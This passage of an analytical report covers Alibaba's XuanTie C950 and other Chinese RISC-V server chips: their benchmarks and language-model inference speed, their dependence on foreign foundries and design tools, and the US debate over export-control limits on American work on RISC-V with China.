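TechPowerUp's *RISC-V Breakthrough* reports SpacemiT's own figure, which works out to about 23 points at 2.5 GHz, a third of the C950's score.

SPEC, the consortium behind the suite, replaced it in 2017 and retired it the next year. The programs date from a time when a gigabyte was a lot of memory. Modern caches hold much more of their data, so slow memory hurts a processor's performance less than it would on current software. Compiler writers have also had two decades to tune for these 12 programs, and two companies' scores can differ because of compiler settings alone. A single-core integer score also doesn't show how fast the vector and matrix units are or how much each core slows down when 64 of them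 share the memory, which buyers of AI servers need to know.

Sharwood (2026), in *Alibaba delivers RISC-V server chip optimized to run China's top AI models*, reports that photographs from the launch appear to show a score on the 2017 suite as well. The article prints it as "2.6GHz", presumably meaning 2.6 points per GHz, or about 8.3 at full speed. Laurie Kirk, a researcher at Google, judged the C950 nearly level with Apple's M1, a laptop chip from 2020. Like the C950, the M1 ran at 3.2 GHz and was made on a 5-nanometre process, so Alibaba's lag is mostly a matter of design skill. On this measure Alibaba was a little over five years behind Apple, but the C950 is far ahead of any RISC-V core that Sophgo or SpacemiT has put on sale.

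Independent figures exist only for older cores. *Performance Evaluation of Fast Fourier Transforms on Emerging RISC-V Hardware* (2026) found that SpacemiT's X100 and the XuanTie C920v2 in Sophgo's SG2044 reached about 15% of the speed of an AMD Zen 5 core. Alibaba says the C950 is more than three times as fast as the C920. Tripling 15% would put the C950 at a little under half the speed of a Zen 5 core, but its gain may be larger or smaller on Fourier transforms, which depend on vector arithmetic.

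Nick Brown, who measured the SG2044 for the study described earlier, was among the first outsiders to try the C950. He told Alibaba's conference that it was the first RISC-V processor comparable to mainstream server products. DAMO added that the C950 beats "some mainstream products", which it did not name, by more than 30% in cloud networking and storage.

### Thirty tokens a second

On 19 August 2026 DAMO announced that the C950 had run Qwen3.8-27B, one of Alibaba's own language models, without a GPU. The chip produced 30 tokens a second, the first within 1.9 seconds. 钟 (2026), in *阿里玄铁C950成全球首款原生运行27B大模型的RISC-V服务器CPU*, says these results were measured on a 64-core chip made with TSMC's 5-nanometre process. If so, it was a test chip, since Meng expects no server product before 2027. The article does not give the precision of the model's weights, which strongly affects the result.

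Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, which means it uses all 27 billion weights for every token. The processor therefore normally reads the whole model from memory for each token, so the memory bandwidth it needs is the size of the weights multiplied by the number of tokens per second.

| Bits per weight | Data read per token | Bandwidth for 30 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 405 GB/s |
| 8 | 27 GB | 810 GB/s |
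| 16 | 54 GB | 1,620 GB/s |

Actual 4-bit files are slightly bigger. *Qwen3.8-27B → CMF* lists two, at 14.3 and 15.4 GB, which raise the requirement to 429 and 462 GB/s respectively.

钟 puts the C950's memory bandwidth at more than four times that of the C920. The C920 is a core, so its bandwidth depends on the chip around it. If the comparison is with the SG2044, which reached 107 GB/s in the Bologna tests, the C950 has more than 428 GB/s. By this rough check, that is about enough for 4-bit weights and far too little for 8-bit ones.

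The model can run at the same speed with less memory bandwidth. According to vLLM's *Qwen3.8-27B*, it comes with a draft head, a small addition that guesses several tokens ahead. The full model then checks the guesses in one pass, and when they are right, one reading of the weights yields two or more tokens. AMD used this method to reach up to 24.5 tokens a second with the same model on its Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a PC processor with about 256 GB/s of bandwidth. Without the draft head, that speed would require 331 GB/s even at 4 bits. The C950 could have reached 30 tokens a second the same way with modest memory bandwidth.

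The result is therefore plausible at 4 bits, with or without drafting, and the speed is useful for one person. An Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card, generates about 49 tokens a second on a 4-bit version without drafting. The 1.9 seconds is harder to interpret because 钟 gives no prompt length. Reading a prompt takes about 54 billion operations per token, so a 1,000-token prompt would imply a respectable 28 trillion operations a second, but a 50-token prompt would imply only about 1.4 trillion.

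At the launch in March, Alibaba had also advertised support for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token (22 billion in Qwen's case). They need a lot of memory, but their bandwidth per token is close to that of the 27-billion-parameter model.

### What the C950 still needs

Alibaba did not say who made the 5-nanometre silicon. TrendForce cites sources of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei who thought it might be TSMC, and 钟 says it was. A Chinese company that uses TSMC relies on a Taiwanese manufacturer that follows American export rules.

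In October 2024, Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, which built the SG2044 around Alibaba's cores, after a chip matching one Sophgo had ordered turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The US Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo could still use RISC-V and had a Chinese supplier for its cores, but it also needed a foundry to make its chips.

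Firms in good standing also have trouble getting enough production. 冀 reports that some exhibitors at the RISC-V summit in Shenzhen in October 2026 had orders for 60,000 units but had delivered only 20,000 to 30,000, because foundries serve their biggest customers first. Analysts interviewed by CNBC saw the C950's value mainly in making Alibaba's supply more resilient, and expected limited capacity to hold back production.

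Design software is a second foreign dependency. Alibaba has not said which tools it used for the C950, but it has released a small XuanTie core, the C906, as open source. *X-OPM* (2026) prepared that core for a TSMC process with software from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. A Synopsys engineer said in 2023 that the company could sell Huawei only a version of its software with limited functions. In *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the Chinese analyst Ma Jihua still names design software and the most advanced lithography machines as main bottlenecks.

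A server built around the C950 will also need a lot of fast memory, as the language model test shows. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, but China has its own producer, CXMT, so getting ordinary server memory is less of a problem than getting access to a 5-nanometre process.

DAMO contributes its compiler work to GNU and LLVM, the open-source projects on which most RISC-V programmers rely. But programs use the matrix engine through Alibaba's proprietary matrix extension, which is at version 0.5. Meng concedes that such additions have led to "staged fragmentation", but expects it to pass. Rong Zhicheng, co-founder of RiVAI, a Shenzhen designer of RISC-V processors, says that adapting and tuning the software for one high-end processor can take more than a year.

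Much of this work comes from abroad, which may be why Alibaba presents RISC-V as a cooperative effort. *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research* (Shen, 2026) reports that Alibaba vice-president Qi Xiaoning described American, Chinese, Indian, Brazilian and European firms as working "as one unified ecosystem". It also attributes RISC-V's popularity in China to the wish to rely less on foreign technology. These accounts can both be true, since a Chinese cloud company would like a processor that no foreign firm can withhold and that runs the same Linux as everyone else's.

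### SpacemiT's V100 and the XiangShan cores

SpacemiT, a Hangzhou company, has been more cautious with the Vital Stone V100, a server processor it presented in October 2026. ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026) lists 40 of SpacemiT's own X100 cores, 6 XiangShan cores and a power rating of 120 watts. SpacemiT says the V100 is the first processor to comply fully with the RISC-V server platform specification.

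XiangShan is an open-source core design from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. Anyone can take its source code, change it and manufacture it, whereas customers for an Arm core or Alibaba's C950 depend on the owner's willingness to license it. Alibaba, Tencent, ZTE and the two state telecom operators are working on XiangShan, and DAMO signed an agreement at the C950 launch to develop the next generation jointly. Alibaba is helping to build a free competitor to its own licensed cores, perhaps because a widely used open core would attract software that also runs on XuanTie. However, XiangShan supplies only 6 of the 46 cores in the V100.

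SpacemiT makes the V100 on a 12-nanometre process. ServerNews does not name the foundry, but mainland China's SMIC has produced chips at 14 nanometres since 2019, so China could replace a 12-nanometre process domestically much more easily than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. But an X100 core at the V100's 2.4 GHz would score only about 22 on SPECint2006, against the C950's 70. The V100's eight memory channels can deliver at most 307 GB/s, which would limit the 27-billion-parameter model to about 23 tokens a second at 4 bits without drafting. The lower speed may not matter much for storage servers and ordinary web services, which SpacemiT is also targeting.

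### The Zhenwu V900

Alibaba does most of its AI arithmetic on chips other than the C950. T-Head had delivered 470,000 of its own AI chips by February 2026, and on 22 September it announced the next one, the Zhenwu V900. It plans to start volume production and sales in the first quarter of 2027. T-Head says the V900 is about three times as fast as its predecessor, the M890, and calls it the most powerful AI chip in China. The company has not published even a theoretical figure for operations per second (Downing, 2026, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*).

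The V900 uses what T-Head describes as its own parallel computing architecture. Alibaba owns that architecture, so no foreign licensor can withdraw it, even without an open standard. Makers of GPUs and other accelerators need an open standard less than makers of host processors do, because accelerator customers mostly use the chips through the supplier's own compilers and libraries. Huawei's Ascend accelerators also have a proprietary architecture. Zhang reports that Bernstein Research expects Huawei's share of the Chinese AI chip market to rise to about 50% in 2026 and Nvidia's to fall from about 40% to 8%.

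## The calls in Congress to restrict American work on RISC-V with China

Since October 2023, members of both parties in Congress have pressed the Commerce Department to tighten the rules on American collaboration with Chinese companies on RISC-V. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to foundries, design software and AI chips, but they don't stop an engineer at Google from drafting a RISC-V extension with an engineer from Huawei.

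### The 2023 requests

The campaign began when four lawmakers gave statements to Reuters. Mike Gallagher, Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wanted the Commerce Department to require any American person or company to get an export licence before working with Chinese entities on RISC-V. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, to act, and said he would pursue legislation if it did not. Republican Senator Marco Rubio called for broader controls. Democratic Senator Mark Warner feared that export law could not deal with open-source technology.

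On 1 November, 17 representatives and Rubio sent the request in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023) published. They proposed requiring a licence for US persons, meaning American citizens, residents and companies, who engage with China on "RISC-V technology, or other instruction set architecture". They wanted the government to know what Americans were doing with Chinese partners and to be able to stop them from passing on expertise. The proposal did not define "engaging" or set a performance threshold, so it could have covered a washing machine controller as well as a server processor. The legislators also asked Raimondo to answer, by 1 December, five questions about Chinese dominance, security risks and the administration's plans.

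The department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and considering whether it had suitable powers to address them, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. It added that it had to be careful not to harm American companies in international RISC-V groups. Three months later, BIS instead loosened its rules on all standards work, including work with listed Chinese companies.

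As of early December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have adopted any restriction on RISC-V. Its latest major chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It mainly targets foreign data centres that supply AI computing power to Chinese companies, shipments of AI chips to five more countries, and chip designers' access to foundries.

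### Warner's letter and the board seats

Warner raised the subject again on 30 September 2025 in a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Warner (2025) urged BIS to look more closely at open technology projects, especially those that give Chinese firms a role in governance. He also asked it to identify the important open-source and standards organisations and to write guidance for American companies on joining them and using their technology. He did not ask for a general licence requirement.

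Warner's most far-reaching suggestion was that BIS consider using its "deemed export" authority where American firms contribute to projects that listed Chinese firms help govern. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. He was also concerned about bodies outside RISC-V, such as the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used AI software.

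Warner wrote that Chinese firms held nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board, including Huawei and Phytium, which are both on the Entity List. He gave no source for the proportion, which fits the organisation's premier members, its top tier, much better than its board. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* counts 12 Chinese and 9 American companies among 24 premier members, but describes the board as split among the United States, China and Europe, with the Americans slightly ahead.

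The two groups can differ because premier membership does not always seem to bring a board seat. Under RISC-V International's election rules (2026), one class of premier members elects three directors jointly with the strategic members, another tier. CSIS gives no seat count, so Warner's "nearly half" is unproven and may be too high, though the Chinese share of seats could still be large.

Chinese firms have a say in technical decisions. RISC-V International's *2026-05-06 TSC Meeting* (2026) lists Huawei, Tencent and ZTE as voting members of the technical steering committee, along with Google, Nvidia and Qualcomm. A Qualcomm engineer chairs the committee. The participant list doesn't mark the three Chinese companies or Nvidia as present that day.

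### What an American engineer may do now

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover technology and software as well as physical goods, but exclude some information. The table shows how they apply to four things an American engineer might do.

| Act | Licence needed? | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Post a RISC-V specification online | No | Exclusion for published information |
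| Discuss an unpublished draft with Huawei present | Usually not | Exclusion for standards work |
| Sell a core design to a company on the Entity List | Yes | Entity List |
| Help a Chinese company design an advanced chip | Sometimes | Entity List and controls on US persons |

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public web page is enough, except for some encryption software and files for making firearms. Huawei can therefore download a ratified RISC-V specification even if Americans wrote all of it. It can also download an open-source core, because published hardware design files are outside the EAR too, according to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*. The foundation, which hosts many open-source projects,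 says that bringing published technology under the EAR would be a major policy shift and that it knows of no discussion of doing so.

**Discussing a draft.** An unpublished draft doesn't qualify as published, so the engineer must rely on a second exclusion, which BIS created in July 2024. Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* sets three conditions:

1. The engineer releases the information for a standards-related activity, such as developing, revising or testing compliance with a standard.
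2. The information is in a permitted category. It may be EAR99, the label for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List, or on the list for anti-terrorism reasons only. Certain encryption and spacecraft technology also qualifies.
3. The standard is already published, or the participants intend to publish it.

A draft extension easily meets the first and third conditions, since RISC-V International drafts extensions in order to publish them. The second depends on what the engineer says. Explaining what a proposed matrix instruction does should normally count as EAR99. Explaining how an unreleased AI accelerator carries it out could reveal technology that the EAR control more strictly, and holding the conversation in a standards meeting would not exempt it. BIS still limits the exclusion to certain categories, although an industry alliance, TTRA, told the agency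 that it had no clear legal basis for doing so (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

SiFive would need a licence to sell Huawei even a small core. A company's proprietary core design is unpublished, and selling it is not standards work. The Entity List therefore applies, and Huawei's listing covers everything subject to the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule, *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*.

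Subsidiaries are a weak point in this control. On the day of Warner's letter, BIS published a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, but it later suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. While the rule is suspended, supplying a listed company's subsidiary doesn't automatically require the same licence, unless BIS has listed the subsidiary separately, as it has many of Huawei's.

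An engineer who gives a Chinese client unpublished American technology while helping with a design is exporting it, and needs a licence if the client is on the Entity List or the technology is controlled for export to China. Controls on US persons can apply even when everything the engineer supplies is foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced these controls for advanced chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and the current text is in the eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*.

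These controls apply mainly to shipping, transmitting or servicing items for chip development or production at a Chinese-owned facility that makes advanced chips. An engineer who advises a design company with no factory may well fall outside them. The controls also exclude published information and exempt individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless the company is majority Chinese-owned. A stricter ban covers support for Chinese military intelligence, including any contract or employment that may assist it.

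Even if the engineer's help is legal, the client still needs a foundry to make the chip. The November 2026 rule gives some chip designers fewer ways to convince a foundry that an advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip for data centres, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Which designers are affected depends on where they or their parent companies are based.

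### What a restriction would have to change

The lawmakers wrote in 2023 that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already gave the Commerce Department the authority it needed. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official and export control lawyer, told Reuters that regulating open technical discussion was rare but not impossible, and that the chip rules could provide a framework. The Georgetown research centre CSET called regulation of RISC-V "legally tenuous".

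The current regulations would be difficult to apply to RISC-V work. BIS can extend the controls on US persons by notifying them that an activity could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It used the weapons argument for advanced chip production, but applying it to a committee that defines instructions for all kinds of processors would be much harder to justify. Warner's deemed-export proposal has a similar problem, because information outside the EAR isn't controlled technology. To cover ordinary RISC-V contributions, BIS would first have to narrow the exclusions for published information or standards work.

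RISC-V International's Swiss address protects it less than these exclusions do. CSET and CSIS both argue that Washington cannot stop a Swiss body from publishing standards or admitting Chinese members. But American members remain subject to American law wherever they meet, and the 2023 letter noted that much of the work reportedly depends on American engineers. If BIS ordered those engineers to stop, the Swiss address would not help them. A published specification would be outside the EAR whether it came from Delaware or Zurich.

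### The case for restricting RISC-V

The lawmakers' best argument is that RISC-V weakens American leverage over China. The announcement of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (2023) describes Western dominance of chip design as a chokepoint that the United States has already used. Arm, for example, refused to sell Alibaba its fastest server cores. Every improvement that Americans make to the RISC-V standard also makes Chinese cores more useful.

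CSET opposes restrictions but explains more precisely how RISC-V could weaken export controls. Today's controls concentrate on AI chips, which usually use their makers' own instruction sets, so RISC-V does little to undermine them. But BIS does not intend to raise its performance thresholds, and ordinary processors may eventually exceed them. China would then need to design the restricted processors itself, and RISC-V would make that easier.

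On this view, a restriction that only delayed Chinese development by a few years could still be worthwhile if American engineers contribute knowledge that Chinese companies would struggle to replace. Serge Leef, a manager at the Pentagon research agency DARPA, thought it "not unlikely" that RISC-V was saving China 20 years of engineering. Warner adds that American companies helped create the problem by backing open standards to avoid paying licence fees to firms in allied countries.

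There is little evidence for such a transfer. The 2023 letter does not identify any design or technique that a Chinese company obtained through RISC-V International. It cites the AI chip company Biren, which is on the Entity List and "reportedly working with RISC-V technology", but does not specify what Biren uses it for. Its claim that China shipped half of all RISC-V chips comes from an article by Ni Guangnan, one of RISC-V's leading Chinese advocates, and the figure itself is doubtful. Leef's figure of 20 years is hard to reconcile with the fact that Alibaba still had to design the C950 itself.

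The letter shows that Chinese institutions with military ties are interested in RISC-V. A Chinese RISC-V committee formed in 2023 included the National University of Defense Technology and Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, both on the Entity List. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that American participation meets that demand.

The leverage argument has also weakened since November 2023, when RISC-V International had not yet ratified RVA23 or the server platform specification. Both are now public, and a licence requirement cannot change that. A new restriction would affect only later work, such as the matrix extensions, and software that Americans have yet to write.

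### The replies

Opponents of a restriction first point to what the standard contains. RISC-V International answered the 2023 statements with an open letter that did not mention China. The organization denied supplying chip designs, open-source cores or proprietary technology, and compared RISC-V to Ethernet and USB, according to HotHardware's *RISC-V Issues Open Standards Warning As US Lawmakers Mull Restrictions*. Nigel Cory of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that policymakers misunderstood standards meetings, where he said participants usually discuss technical functions, not confidential technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Don’t Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says*. CSIS likewise says that firms keep their sensitive designs private and compete on them.

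This argument is convincing for the text of the standard, but less so for the lawmakers' worry about expertise. An engineer can explain why an instruction would be slow in hardware without revealing a circuit, and a less experienced designer may learn a lot from the explanation. Neither ITIF nor CSIS cites a study of what people exchange in RISC-V meetings.

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American hardware designer whose products use RISC-V, wrote to the White House about the proposed restrictions and published the letter as *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*. The processor core he uses, VexRiscv, was developed in Europe, so a restriction would cut him off from colleagues abroad without stopping their work. He also warns that teachers might drop RISC-V for fear of accidentally teaching someone from an embargoed organisation, and that American companies would pay royalties to Arm, which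 isn't American. He wants the government to invest in American RISC-V companies instead. SiFive's vice president, Jack Kang, compared a restriction to a ban on working on the internet. Both Huang and SiFive have a commercial interest, but the European core is still a good example of how much RISC-V work happens outside American control.

CSET expects standards work to continue without the Americans. Start-ups might move abroad, while large companies might go back to proprietary instruction sets. ITIF fears that American firms would be left with a US-only version of RISC-V and would have to design expensive chips for two standards. These predictions are reasonable, given that Chinese companies already make up half the premier members, but CSET admits that it is unclear whether restrictions would significantly hinder Chinese chip design. CSIS overstates how much American industry depends on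 RISC-V when it says that Nvidia's CUDA cores use it. Only the controllers in Nvidia's GPUs do.

### What happened after the Huawei listing

The opponents' best evidence comes from telecommunications. When BIS put Huawei, a major participant in 5G standards, on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, American companies needed licences to share technology with it. CSET says the controls forced American firms out of important standards bodies. But six days after the listing, BIS issued a temporary licence that allowed necessary work on 5G standards with Huawei, and it later extended the licence to August 2020.

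In June 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed limited releases of technology to Huawei in standards organisations, but American companies complained that the definitions still discouraged them from taking part. The permission also did not cover other companies on the Entity List, which were often in the same meetings. According to BIS, American firms stopped sharing information, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. A 2022 rule covered most listed companies but left out more than 400 that had been listed under other provisions. BIS did not remove qualifying standards work from the Export Administration Regulations altogether until July 2024, five years after Huawei was listed. It concluded that losing American leadership was a far greater security threat than releasing low-level technology to listed companies.

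That conclusion is more credible because it comes from the agency that imposed the controls. Still, BIS relied largely on comments from companies and standards organisations, which wanted looser rules, and it did not measure how many standards changed or how much business Americans lost. The Huawei listing discouraged American companies from 5G meetings unintentionally, whereas the licence proposed in 2023 would have targeted American participation directly, with no exception for standards work. The licence would probably have discouraged American companies from RISC-V meetings at least as much.
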